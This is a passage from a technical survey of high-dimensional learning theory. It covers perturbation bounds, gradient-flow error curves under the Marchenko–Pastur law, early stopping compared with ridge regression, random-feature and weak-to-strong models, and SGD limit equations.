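For two invertible matrices,

$$A^{-1}-B^{-1} = A^{-1}(B-A)B^{-1}.$$

If $A$ and $B$ are sample covariances plus $\lambda I$, both inverses have operator norm at most $1/\lambda$, so the inverses differ by at most $\|A-B\|/\lambda^2$. When $\|A-B\| = 0.01$, this bound is 0.01 for $\lambda = 1$ but 1 for $\lambda = 0.1$, where the inverses themselves have norm at most 10. This is why many theorems are stated for a fixed positive $\lambda$ as $n$ goes to infinity.

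The bound is less useful when training has made some singular values of $F$ much larger than $\sqrt n$, because a small change in $F$ can then make a large change in $F^\top F/n$. Moniri and colleagues compare the minimum values of the two ridge objectives instead. Write $a$ for the second-layer weights. All-zero weights give the objective the value $\|y\|^2/n$, so the best weights satisfy $\lambda\|a\|^2 \le \|y\|^2/n$ and stay bounded. For bounded weights, the change in the fit from replacing $F$ by $F_\ell$ is at most

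$$\frac1n\,\|F-F_\ell\|\,\|a\|\,\big(\|y-Fa\|+\|y-F_\ell a\|\big).$$

The factors have sizes $o(\sqrt n)$, $O_P(1)$ and $O_P(\sqrt n)$, so their product divided by $n$ vanishes. Each minimiser is therefore almost optimal for the other objective, and the two minimum values have the same limit.

Singular vectors are more sensitive to perturbations, because their stability depends on the gaps between singular values. The diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 1 has the first axis as its top singular vector. Adding 0.01 in both off-diagonal positions turns that vector by about 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 2 and 1, the same perturbation turns it by about 0.6 degrees. In general, Wedin's theorem bounds the rotation by a constant times the perturbation's operator norm divided by the gap.

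The perturbation need not be small in absolute terms. Moniri and colleagues treat the whole untrained feature matrix as the perturbation and the few large rank-one terms that training adds as the signal. When there is one such term and the step size grows like $n^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/4, the singular vector converges to its limit at the rate $n^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, $n^{-\alpha}$ is 0.25 for 1,000 samples and still 0.06 for a million.

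### From the training objective to the test error

Equal minimum values do not imply equal test errors. The penalty $\lambda\|a\|^2$ keeps the two minimisers close in ordinary distance, but the test error weights that distance by the covariance of the features, and some eigenvalues of that covariance grow without limit after a large gradient step.

To get round this, theorists add a small multiple $\zeta$ of the test error to the training objective. Let

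$$M(\zeta) = \min_a\Big[\frac1n\|y-Fa\|^2+\lambda\|a\|^2+\zeta\,E_{\text{test}}(a)\Big].$$

Nobody could train this way, since the test error is unknown, but that does not matter in a proof. Let $\hat a$ be the ordinary ridge solution, the minimiser at $\zeta = 0$. Inserting $\hat a$ into the perturbed objective gives $M(\zeta) \le M(0)+\zeta E_{\text{test}}(\hat a)$. Using this for $\zeta$ and for $-\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is positive and small enough that the minimum exists in both cases, gives

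$$\frac{M(\zeta)-M(0)}{\zeta} \;\le\; E_{\text{test}}(\hat a) \;\le\; \frac{M(0)-M(-\zeta)}{\zeta}.$$

The test error is therefore the slope of $M$ at zero. For example, suppose a model has one weight $a$, training objective $(a-1)^2$ and test error $(a-0.8)^2+1$. The training objective is smallest at $a = 1$, where the test error is 1.04. The average slope of $M$ is 1.036 between $0$ and $0.1$, and 1.044 between $-0.1$ and $0$.

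Suppose that, for each fixed $\zeta$, replacing $F$ by $F_\ell$ changes $M(\zeta)$ by an amount that vanishes as $n \to \infty$. The slopes then change by a vanishing amount divided by $\zeta$, so the proof takes $n$ to infinity with $\zeta$ fixed and shrinks $\zeta$ afterwards. If the limit of $M$ has a derivative at zero, both test errors converge to that derivative.

Moniri and colleagues call the device a free-energy trick and use a variant with positive $\zeta$ and no derivatives. They suppose that the two test errors have different limits and pick the value halfway between them. Restricting the weights to those with test error below that value leaves the minimum unchanged for one feature matrix but raises it for the other. However, each restricted minimum is the largest value over $\zeta$ of $M(\zeta)$ minus $\zeta$ times the halfway value. The two versions of $M$ agree in the limit,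 so the restricted minima must agree too, which is a contradiction. The theorem assumes that both test errors converge and proves only that their limits are equal.

### Errors over many steps

A training run of $d$ steps adds up $d$ small errors, and the result depends on whether they cancel. Consider stochastic gradient descent with a new sample at every step, and follow one summary statistic $u$, such as the squared distance between the weights and the target. With a step size of order $1/d$, one step changes it by

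$$u_{k+1}-u_k = \frac{1}{d}f(u_k)+\xi_k+\text{smaller terms},$$

where $f$ gives the average change and $\xi_k$ has mean zero whatever happened before. Mean-zero increments of this kind are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If each has size 0.0001 and there are 10,000 steps, the total would be 1 if they all had the same sign, but it is typically about 0.01. Doob's inequality extends this from the end of the run to its worst moment.

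The statistic should therefore follow the solution of $v'(t) = f(v(t))$ with time $t = k/d$. However, an error made early changes every later value of $f(u_k)$. If $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the change in its argument, and $\delta$ bounds the accumulated noise and the smaller terms, the distance $e(t)$ between $u$ and $v$ satisfies

$$e(t)\le\delta+L\int_0^t e(s)\,ds, \qquad\text{which implies}\qquad e(t)\le\delta e^{Lt}.$$

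If the remainder satisfies $r(t) \le \delta + L\int_0^t r(s)\,ds$, Grönwall's inequality gives $r(t) \le \delta e^{Lt}$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, this bound is 0.027 at $t = 1$, 0.20 at $t = 3$ and 1.5 at $t = 5$. For any fixed end time the exponential is a constant, and since $\delta$ is typically of order $d^{-1/2}$, the bound tends to zero as $d$ grows. This is why theorems of this type fix the time horizon first. Doubling the horizon at the same accuracy requires a dimension of order $d^2$.

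Grönwall's inequality often gives a bound that is far too large. If $f(u) = -2u$, for example, old errors shrink with time, but the bound still grows like $e^{2t}$ because it depends only on the size of the slope, not its sign.

Paquette's theorem for linear regression with correlated inputs has the same exponential. It bounds the gap between stochastic gradient descent and a continuous-time model by a constant times $e^{Ck/d}\,d^{-1/2+9\epsilon}$ for up to $(d\log d)/C$ steps, where $\epsilon$ is a small number that sets how heavy the tails of the data may be. The factor $d^{-1/2+9\epsilon}$ comes from the mean-zero sums, since the systematic error is only of order $d^{-1+9\epsilon}$. If $C$ is the same constant in the bound and the step limit, the exponential reaches $d$ by the end of the allowed run and outweighs this factor, so the bound is informative for less than half of the run.

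Full-batch gradient descent uses all the samples at every step. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) describes the exact results for this method in the proportional limit as essentially limited to a constant number of steps. Training times that grow with the problem size need other arguments.

### Limit theorems and stated rates

*High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) proves a typical limit theorem. The proof uses an auxiliary step size to split the distance between the finite-size process and its limit into three parts. It controls these parts with the union bound and Markov's inequality, sending $n$ and $d$ to infinity first and then the step size to zero. Because the limits are taken in this order, the step size is never tied to $n$, and the argument gives no convergence rate. A remainder of $1/\log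 n$, which is still about 0.07 at a million samples, would satisfy such a theorem.

Stark and Dörnemann give a rate for the remainder. For ridge-type inverses $G$ and any fixed matrix $\Theta$, they replace $\mathrm{tr}(\Theta G)$ by a deterministic formula with error $O_P(\|\Theta\|_F/\sqrt n)$. This is $n^{-1/2}$ for a quadratic form in a single unit vector and $n^{-1}$ for the normalised trace, so at $n = 10{,}000$ the errors are of order 0.01 and 0.0001. The result requires only bounded fourth moments and a bounded population covariance. It holds simultaneously for all penalties $\lambda$ in a closed range above zero, so it covers a penalty chosen from the data. The constant is unspecified, so the rate does not give an error bar for any particular $n$.

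For gradient descent on reused data, Han and Xu (2024), in *Gradient Descent Inference in Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove a non-asymptotic bound, one that holds at every finite size. It covers non-convex losses and inputs that are not Gaussian. After $t$ steps the error is at most

$$B^{c_t}\,d^{-1/c_t},$$

where $B$ collects the constants of the problem and $c_t$ grows with $t$. Han and Xu note that their proof gives $c_t \le t^{c_0t}$ for some universal $c_0$, and that this is probably far from the best possible. If $c_0$ were 1, the bound for three steps would have $c_t = 27$, and halving it would take a dimension about 134 million times larger. Simulations are a much better guide to the actual error at moderate sizes.

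## Full-batch gradient descent on linear models

After one gradient step, the errors of a linear model depend on the first few moments of the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X/n$. Each further step adds higher moments, so the errors after many steps depend on the whole distribution of eigenvalues. In the proportional limit that distribution has an explicit formula, and the error curve for the entire run follows from it.

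### One equation for each eigenvector

When the step size is small, gradient descent from zero closely follows the gradient flow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac1n X^\top(y-Xw), \qquad w(0)=0,$$

where the time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$. Let $v_i$ be the eigenvectors of $\hat\Sigma$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and let $\delta_i = v_i\cdot(w-\beta_\star)$ be the error of the weights along $v_i$. Substituting the labels gives

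$$\frac{d\delta_i}{dt} = -\lambda_i\delta_i + b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac1n\, v_i\cdot X^\top\varepsilon.$$

No other component appears in this equation, so a run with $d$ weights splits into $d$ separate one-dimensional problems, with solutions

$$\delta_i(t) = -e^{-\lambda_i t}\,(v_i\cdot\beta_\star) + \frac{1-e^{-\lambda_i t}}{\lambda_i}\,b_i.$$

Given $X$, the noise $b_i$ has mean zero and variance $\tau^2\lambda_i/n$. Squaring, averaging over the noise and summing over $i$ gives the mean excess test error:

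$$\sum_{i=1}^d\Big[(v_i\cdot\beta_\star)^2e^{-2\lambda_it}+\frac{\tau^2}{n}\,\frac{(1-e^{-\lambda_it})^2}{\lambda_i}\Big].$$

For $k$ steps of a finite size $\eta$, the factor $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^k$ replaces $e^{-\lambda_it}$. Setting $k=1$ recovers the one-step formula.

As in the one-step calculation, the first part tends to $r^2$ times an average over the eigenvalues, here of $e^{-2\lambda t}$. The second part is a sum of $d$ terms divided by $n$, which tends to $\tau^2\gamma$ times an average. Writing $\mu$ for the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues, we get

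$$\|w(t)-\beta_\star\|^2 \;\to\; r^2\int e^{-2\lambda t}\,d\mu(\lambda)+\tau^2\gamma\int\frac{(1-e^{-\lambda t})^2}{\lambda}\,d\mu(\lambda).$$

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves this limit for the mean error when the direction of the target is random, and the inputs need not be Gaussian. With 500 samples and 1,000 weights, the finite-size and limiting curves lie on top of each other.

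### The Marchenko–Pastur law and the trace of the resolvent

For standard normal inputs, $\mu$ is the Marchenko–Pastur law, with density

$$\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm=(1\pm\sqrt\gamma)^2,$$

between $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$. If $\gamma>1$, there are more weights than samples, and the law also has a point mass of $1-1/\gamma$ at zero for the directions in which the training inputs do not vary at all.

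We can derive the law by removing one sample at a time, as in the analysis of ridge regression. Let $G=(\hat\Sigma+zI)^{-1}$ with $z>0$. This matrix is the resolvent of $\hat\Sigma$, and its normalised trace $m(z)=\mathrm{tr}\,G/d$ is the average of $1/(\lambda+z)$ over the eigenvalues. Taking the trace of $\hat\Sigma G+zG=I$ and dividing by $d$ gives

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{x_i^\top Gx_i}{n}+z\,m=1.$$

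Removing sample $i$ shows that each $x_i^\top Gx_i/n$ is close to $q/(1+q)$ with $q=\mathrm{tr}\,G/n=\gamma m$. There are $n$ such terms, so in the limit

$$\frac{m}{1+\gamma m}+z\,m=1.$$

This is a quadratic equation for $m$. Its solution, continued to complex $z$, determines the density, because the imaginary part of $m$ just below the point $-\lambda$ is $\pi$ times the density at $\lambda$. Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the same equation from correlation and response functions, and their method also works when the training dynamics do not split into separate equations.

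The formula $G\approx m(z)I$ is the simplest deterministic equivalent, meaning a non-random matrix that can replace a random one inside traces against fixed matrices. If the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$, the equivalent of $G$ is proportional to $(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}$, where the effective penalty $\kappa$ is larger than $z$. As $z$ goes to zero with $d>n$, it tends to the solution of

$$\mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}\big]=n.$$

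For $\Sigma=I$ this gives $\kappa=\gamma-1$, so a shortage of samples acts like a ridge penalty even when nobody has added one.

### Bias, variance and the best stopping time

The first integral in the error formula is the bias, the error that would remain if the labels had no noise. It falls throughout training. The second is the variance due to label noise, which rises throughout training. For the running example, $\gamma=0.5$, $r^2=1$ and $\tau^2=0.25$, numerical integration gives:

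| Time $t$ | Bias | Variance | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| $\infty$ | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The error is lowest at about $t=4$. Some finite stopping time is always best when $\tau^2>0$, however weak the noise. The slope of the curve is

$$2\int e^{-\lambda t}\big[\tau^2\gamma(1-e^{-\lambda t})-r^2\lambda e^{-\lambda t}\big]\,d\mu(\lambda).$$

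At $t=0$ this equals $-2r^2$. Late in training $e^{-\lambda t}$ is tiny, so the positive term in the bracket outweighs the negative one and the error rises. Without noise the positive term is absent and the error falls throughout training.

(This split holds the inputs fixed and averages only over label noise. Bordelon and Pehlevan average over the inputs too, so part of the bias here counts as variance for them. At $\gamma=2$, for example, noiseless training ends with an excess error of $0.5r^2$, which they divide into $0.25r^2$ of bias and $0.25r^2$ of variance.)

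### The final errors and the peak at $\gamma=1$

As $t$ goes to infinity with $\gamma<1$, the bias vanishes and the variance tends to the familiar excess error of least squares.

With $\gamma>1$, gradient descent never moves the weights along the $d-n$ directions of eigenvalue zero, so a bias of $r^2(1-1/\gamma)$ remains. The other eigenvalues are a fraction $1/\gamma$ of the total. They are also the eigenvalues of $XX^\top/n$, and the average of their inverses is $1/(\gamma-1)$. The final excess test errors are therefore

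$$\frac{\tau^2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \ (\gamma<1), \qquad r^2\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)+\frac{\tau^2}{\gamma-1}\ \ (\gamma>1).$$

Both go to infinity at $\gamma=1$. The noise $b_i$ has size proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, but a complete fit divides it by $\lambda_i$, so the errors are very large in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. For $\gamma$ away from 1 there is a gap between zero and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. At $\gamma=1$ the gap closes and the eigenvalue density near zero behaves like $1/(\pi\sqrt\lambda)$. With this density in the variance integral, the error grows like $0.66\,\tau^2\sqrt t$, which is slow enough that stopping anywhere near the best time avoids the peak. The table shows how much the peak depends on training to the end, with the best ridge penalty for comparison. As before, $r^2=1$ and $\tau^2=0.25$.

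| $\gamma$ | Trained to convergence | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | $\infty$ | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

With the best penalty, the error rises without a peak as the number of samples per weight falls. At $\gamma=10$ the model learns very little with or without the penalty, since its excess error is close to 1, the value for weights of zero.

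### Early stopping against ridge regression

Ridge regression and gradient flow both shrink the least-squares fit along each eigenvector. With penalty $\lambda_{\text{ridge}}$, ridge fits a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\lambda_{\text{ridge}})$ of the component with eigenvalue $\lambda$, while gradient flow fits a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. The fraction that minimises the error along one eigenvector is $r^2\lambda/(r^2\lambda+\tau^2\gamma)$. Ridge with penalty $\tau^2\gamma/r^2$ gives this fraction for every eigenvalue, but gradient flow would need a different stopping time for each. In the running example these times range from about 1.1 for the largest eigenvalue to 6.1 for the smallest, and $t=4$ is a compromise between them.

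So when the target has no preferred direction, perfectly tuned ridge must have a lower error than optimally stopped gradient flow, but only slightly. In the example its excess error is 0.175, against 0.182 for the best stopping time. Ali and colleagues prove that the ratio of the two minimum errors is always between 1 and 1.22 in this setting. They also show that, for any $\lambda_{\text{ridge}}$, gradient flow stopped at $t = 1/\lambda_{\text{ridge}}$ has a mean squared distance from $\beta_\star$ at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for every input matrix and every target. The proof compares the two shrinkage factors for each eigenvalue, and $1.69$ is the square of the largest ratio between the fitted fractions. In their simulation with 500 samples and 1,000 weights, the minimum errors differed by 0.4%.

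Perfect tuning requires knowing the noise level. In practice people try a handful of settings, and which method does better depends partly on those settings. Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini (2021), in *Comparing Classes of Estimators*, compare $k$ steps of gradient descent with $k$ evenly spaced ridge penalties, still for a target with no preferred direction. If the eigenvalues decay slowly and the noise is weak, the best gradient descent step can be closer to the optimum than the best ridge penalty by an arbitrarily large factor. If the eigenvalues decay fast, ridge has the same advantage.

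The advantage of perfectly tuned ridge also depends on the target having no preferred direction. If the inputs are correlated and the target lies mostly along their high-variance directions, ridge underfits those directions more than gradient flow does. For an eigenvalue of 10 and a penalty of 0.1, ridge leaves about 1% of the signal in that direction unfitted, whereas gradient flow at the matching time $t=10$ leaves a fraction $e^{-100}$. Lowering the penalty would reduce this error but fit more noise in other directions.

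Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, give the strongest comparison so far. For every linear regression problem in a broad class, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time has excess test error within a constant factor of that of ridge. The class requires inputs with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates, up to a linear transformation, and a signal at most a fixed multiple of the noise. The proof also averages over the signs of the target's components. The theorem does not give the constant, which may exceed 1.69. Ridge, however, can be worse than gradient descent by a power of $n$, even with the best penalty. Suppose the $i$-th eigenvalue of the input covariance falls like $i^{-a}$, and let $s$ measure how strongly the target concentrates on the high-variance directions. For $s>1$ there are problems where the error of ridge falls no faster than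 $n^{-2a/(1+2a)}$, while gradient descent achieves $n^{-2as/(1+2as)}$. With $a=2$ and $s=3$ the exponents are 0.80 and 0.92, so the two rates differ by a factor of about 5 at a million samples if the constants are equal.

With correlated inputs, finding the best stopping time is harder. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* also gives a limiting formula for the test error in this case, but the formula is no longer an average over the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$, because the test error weights each direction by the true covariance. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) treats models with infinitely many features and stopping times that grow with $n$. It derives a condition that the best stopping time must satisfy, and leaves practical stopping rules to future work.

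Some models also do not need early stopping when labels are noisy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, study kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs. In the proportional limit, the matrix of similarities between training inputs acts like that of a linear model plus a multiple of the identity. The identity term lets the model fit random labels and also acts as a ridge penalty that remains after training converges. If this penalty is too small, early stopping helps, and if it is too large, the error falls until convergence but another kernel would do better. At the boundary between these cases, fitting every random label gives the lowest error over all the kernels and stopping times they consider.

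Their experiments with image classifiers suggest that this can matter in practice. They trained on 5,600 photographs of cats and dogs with correct labels and 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. Small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best accuracy after memorising all the cars. The kernel theory shows that such behaviour is possible, but does not explain how a network would learn features with the right balance.

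### Random features: the same eigenvalues, a different curve

In a random feature model, a fixed random matrix $A$ turns the $d$ inputs into $N$ features, and gradient descent trains only the weights on those features. The features here are linear, $Ax$. (A later section explains when nonlinear features behave like linear ones with added noise.) Without label noise, the error $h=\beta_\star-A^\top w/N$ follows

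$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-\Big(\frac1NA^\top A\Big)\Big(\frac1nX^\top X\Big)h.$$

Each factor is symmetric, but their product usually is not, so its eigenvectors need not be at right angles. The squared length of $h$ can then grow even though none of its components along those eigenvectors grows.

For example, suppose the model has one feature, along a unit vector $u$, and one training sample, along a unit vector $v$, with $u\cdot v=0.1$ and target $\beta_\star=v$. The model can move its effective weights only along $u$, which is almost perpendicular to $v$, so it has to move them 10 units to fit the label, and the excess test error rises from 1 to 99. The only nonzero eigenvalue of the matrix that governs this motion is 0.01. If the matrix were symmetric with the same eigenvalues, 0.01 along $u$ and zero in all perpendicular directions, the error would fall steadily from 1 to 0.99.

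Bordelon and Pehlevan show that this effect survives in the proportional limit. They solve for the test error of the random feature model and find that it can fall and then rise during training with noiseless labels. It ends at

$$r^2\,\frac{1-N/d}{1-N/n}\ \ (N<n,\ N<d), \qquad r^2\,\frac{1-n/d}{1-n/N}\ \ (n<N,\ n<d),$$

and at zero if both $n$ and $N$ exceed $d$. With $n=d/2$ and $N=d/4$, the final error is $1.5r^2$, which is worse than not training at all. When $N=n<d$ the error grows like $\sqrt t$ without limit, and their simulations show the same growth.

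To isolate the role of the eigenvalues, they compare the product of two random projections, $PQ$, with its symmetric version $Q^{1/2}PQ^{1/2}$, which has the same eigenvalues. If the projections keep 50% and 40% of the directions, the squared error starting from a random vector of squared length 1 ends at 2.6 for the plain product and at 0.6 for the symmetric one. Predicting the test error therefore requires both the spectrum and the correlation of the error vector with itself, which depends on the eigenvectors.

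Bordelon and Pehlevan present this as a different mechanism from the amplification of label noise by small eigenvalues. When $N<n$, however, the final error can also be understood as amplified noise. For Gaussian inputs, the part of the target that the $N$ features cannot express is independent of the features, so it acts exactly like label noise of variance $r^2(1-N/d)$. Least squares with $N$ weights multiplies noise by $1/(1-N/n)$, which gives the formula above. The two descriptions use different coordinates, but both show that a model too small for its target can overfit clean labels.

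### A 2026 application: students that beat their teachers

Researchers now use deterministic equivalents to analyse training in several stages. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trained only on a weaker model's outputs can outperform the weaker model. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study this with two random feature networks. The teacher has $N$ neurons and the best possible output weights for the true target, so its only source of error is its finite width. The student is infinitely wide and learns the teacher's predictions by gradient flow on unlimited inputs.

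Let $\psi_j$ be the eigenvalues of the infinitely wide network's kernel. The teacher's limited width again acts like a ridge penalty $\kappa$, which solves

$$\sum_j\frac{\psi_j}{\psi_j+\kappa}=N.$$

This is the earlier equation for $\kappa$ with neurons in place of samples. If the target has squared size 1 and lies entirely along eigenvalue $\psi$, the teacher's error is $\ell=\kappa/(\psi+\kappa)$. On average over its random neurons, the teacher reproduces a fraction $1-\ell$ of the target. The missing part contributes $\ell^2$ to the error, and the remaining $\ell(1-\ell)$ comes from spurious components scattered over other directions. The student learns directions with small eigenvalues slowly. If it stops after learning the target but before picking up most of the spurious components, its error can be close to $\ell^2$, so a teacher with error 0.1 could produce a student with error near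 0.01. A student trained to convergence copies the teacher and has the same error.

Oliveira and Paquette prove that, within their formulas, the student's error is never below the square of the teacher's, whatever the activation, target or stopping time. For networks with ReLU activation ($\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$) and a target that is a polynomial of a single degree on the sphere, they find a stopping time at which the student's error has the same order as the square of the teacher's. With a linear target and $N=d^2$ neurons, for example, the teacher's error falls like $1/d$ and the student's like $1/d^2$. This example is outside the proportional limit because the width grows faster than $d$. The formulas come from a calculation with Gaussian features, and the ReLU results assume, without proof, that the random errors of the real networks approach the formulas' values, though simulations agree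 closely.

When the target mixes several degrees, the improvement can be smaller because the student learns each degree at a different speed. By the time it has learned the slowest part of the target, it may already have copied many of the teacher's mistakes.

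## Stochastic gradient descent with small steps

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one sample or a small batch per step instead of all $n$ samples, so each step takes far less computation but follows a noisy estimate of the gradient. In the simplest version, training uses each sample only once. The weights are then independent of the next sample, which removes the main difficulty in proofs where samples are reused. For uncorrelated inputs, the calculation doesn't need random matrix theory.

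### One update, expanded to second order

Take the linear model with standard normal inputs. At step $k$ a fresh sample $(x_k, y_k)$ arrives, and SGD updates the weights by

$$w_{k+1} = w_k+\frac{\eta}{d}\,e_kx_k, \qquad e_k = y_k-w_k\cdot x_k.$$

The input's squared length is about $d$, so this step changes the model's prediction on $x_k$ by about $\eta e_k$. With $\eta=1$ the model fits the new label almost exactly, and with $\eta=2$ it overshoots to an equally large error of the opposite sign.

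Let $R_k=\|w_k-\beta_\star\|^2$ be the excess test error, and write $z_k=(\beta_\star-w_k)\cdot x_k$, so that $e_k=z_k+\varepsilon_k$. Then

$$R_{k+1}-R_k = -\frac{2\eta}{d}\,e_kz_k+\frac{\eta^2}{d^2}\,e_k^2\,\|x_k\|^2.$$

Given the current weights, $z_k$ is normal with variance $R_k$, so the first term has mean $-2\eta R_k/d$. The second term is quadratic in the step size, and with $d$ fixed and a tiny step it would be negligible. Here $\|x_k\|^2$ is about $d$, which cancels one of the two factors of $1/d$. The exact mean change is

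$$\frac1d\Big[-2\eta R_k+\eta^2(R_k+\tau^2)+\frac{2}{d}\,\eta^2R_k\Big].$$

The last term arises because $z_k$ and $\|x_k\|^2$ are slightly correlated. It is $2/d$ times the $\eta^2R_k$ term before it, or 0.7% at $d=300$, and it does not appear in the limit.

Each update also has a random part of order $1/d$ with mean zero, and over $td$ steps these parts add up to only about $\sqrt{t/d}$. With time $t=k/d$, the excess test error therefore follows

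$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -(2\eta-\eta^2)R+\eta^2\tau^2,$$

which decays exponentially to $\eta\tau^2/(2-\eta)$ if $\eta<2$. For $\eta>2$ the error grows without limit. With $\tau^2=0.25$:

| $\eta$ | Decay rate $2\eta-\eta^2$ | Final excess test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.9 | 0.19 | 4.75 |

The error levels off above zero because noisy labels keep pushing the weights in random directions. A step size above 1 gives the same decay rate as one equally far below 1 (1.5 and 0.5, for example) but a larger final error, so there is no reason to use it here.

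In the running example, with $r^2=1$ and $n=2d$ samples, one pass ends at $t=2$. Training from zero weights with $\eta=0.5$ gives an excess error of 0.29 at that point. Lowering the step size during training according to $\eta=R/(R+\tau^2)$, which makes the error fall as fast as possible at every moment, reduces the final excess error to 0.27.

Late in a long run, this best schedule approaches $\eta=1/t$, which is a step size of $1/k$. This classical choice guarantees convergence for any fixed $d$, but using it for the whole run fails badly in high dimensions, because $1/k$ is above the stability limit of $2/d$ for the first $d/2$ steps. In a simulation with $d=2{,}000$ in Paquette's lecture notes, steps of $1/k$ increase the test error by tens of orders of magnitude. Dividing all the steps by $d$ avoids this, but then the error barely changes over the same number of steps.

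### The critical step size

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, prove a general version of this result. Take any finite list $u$ of summary statistics and any step size $s$, with fresh data at every step. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the new sample, one step changes a statistic by

$$-s\,\nabla u\cdot g+\frac{s^2}{2}\,g^\top(\nabla^2u)\,g+\text{smaller terms}.$$

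The theorem has two main conditions. The derivatives of the loss and of the statistics must not grow too fast with the dimension. The statistics must also close, meaning that in the limit the average size of these changes depends on the weights only through $u$. With time measured as $s$ times the number of steps, the statistics then converge to the solution of

$$du = \big[-f(u)+c(u)\big]dt+\sqrt{V(u)}\,dB,$$

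where $B$ is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. The drift $f$ is what gradient flow on the expected loss would produce. The corrector $c$ comes from the second-order term, and $V$ from the randomness of the first-order term. In linear regression with $s=\eta/d$, $f=2R$ and $c=\eta(R+\tau^2)$.

In all of their examples $V$ is zero for the natural statistics, so the limit is an ordinary differential equation. Random fluctuations reappear on a finer scale near the equation's fixed points. The corrector depends on how $s$ shrinks with the dimension. At most one scale, the critical one, allows $c$ or $V$ to be nonzero. For smaller steps SGD follows gradient flow on the expected loss, as in the classical theory for fixed dimension. For larger steps a limit may not exist. In linear regression the critical scale is $1/d$. A step size of order $d^{-3/2}$ would remove the noise floor,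 but training would take about $d^{3/2}$ samples instead of a constant multiple of $d$.

The corrector can decide whether the model learns anything at all. Suppose each sample is a $d\times d$ matrix $\theta vv^\top$ plus independent standard normal noise in every entry, and SGD looks for a vector $w$ such that $ww^\top$ fits the samples. The summary statistics are the overlap $m=w\cdot v$ and the squared length $q$ of the rest of $w$. For steps of size $c_0/d$, Ben Arous and colleagues derive

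$$\frac{dm}{dt}=4m(\theta-m^2-q), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=-8(m^2+q)(q-c_0).$$

Gradient flow corresponds to $c_0=0$. In that case $q$ tends to zero and $m^2$ to $\theta$, so any positive signal strength gives a nonzero overlap. When $c_0>0$, the noise keeps $q$ at $c_0$. The squared overlap $m^2$ then settles at $\theta-c_0$ if $\theta>c_0$, and otherwise decays to zero even if it starts large. At $c_0=1$ the threshold is $\theta=1$, which is also the known threshold for estimating $v$ from the top eigenvector of a noisy matrix.

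Their most elaborate example is a two-layer network that has to separate clusters of points that no one-layer network can separate (the XOR problem). Describing its training takes 22 summary statistics. From random starting weights, the network has a 29/32 probability of first settling at a classifier with substantial test error. This probability goes to zero as the network gets wider.

### Saad and Solla's equations for two-layer networks

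The physicists David Saad and Sara Solla found the correction term in 1995, in their equations for two-layer networks trained on fresh data. Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, start from a version that is exact at every finite size. Let the student have $N$ neurons with weights $w_i$, and let the labels come from a similar network with $K$ neurons and weights $w^\star_r$. Write $h_i=w_i\cdot x$ and $h^\star_r=w^\star_r\cdot x$ for the inputs to the activations. Up to a constant absorbed in $\eta$, an SGD step adds $\frac{\eta}{d}\,e\,\sigma'(h_i)\,x$ to $w_i$. The overlaps $M_{ir}=w_i\cdot w^\star_r$ and $Q_{ij}=w_i\cdot w_j$ then change by

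$$\Delta M_{ir}=\frac{\eta}{d}\,e\,\sigma'(h_i)\,h^\star_r,$$

$$\Delta Q_{ij}=\frac{\eta}{d}\,e\,\big[\sigma'(h_i)h_j+\sigma'(h_j)h_i\big]+\frac{\eta^2}{d^2}\|x\|^2\,e^2\,\sigma'(h_i)\sigma'(h_j).$$

For large $d$, $\|x\|^2/d$ is close to 1 and the changes average out, so expected values can replace the random terms. With $t=k/d$,

$$\frac{dM_{ir}}{dt}=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[e\,\sigma'(h_i)h^\star_r\big],$$

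$$\frac{dQ_{ij}}{dt}=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[e\,(\sigma'(h_i)h_j+\sigma'(h_j)h_i)\big]+\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^2\sigma'(h_i)\sigma'(h_j)\big].$$

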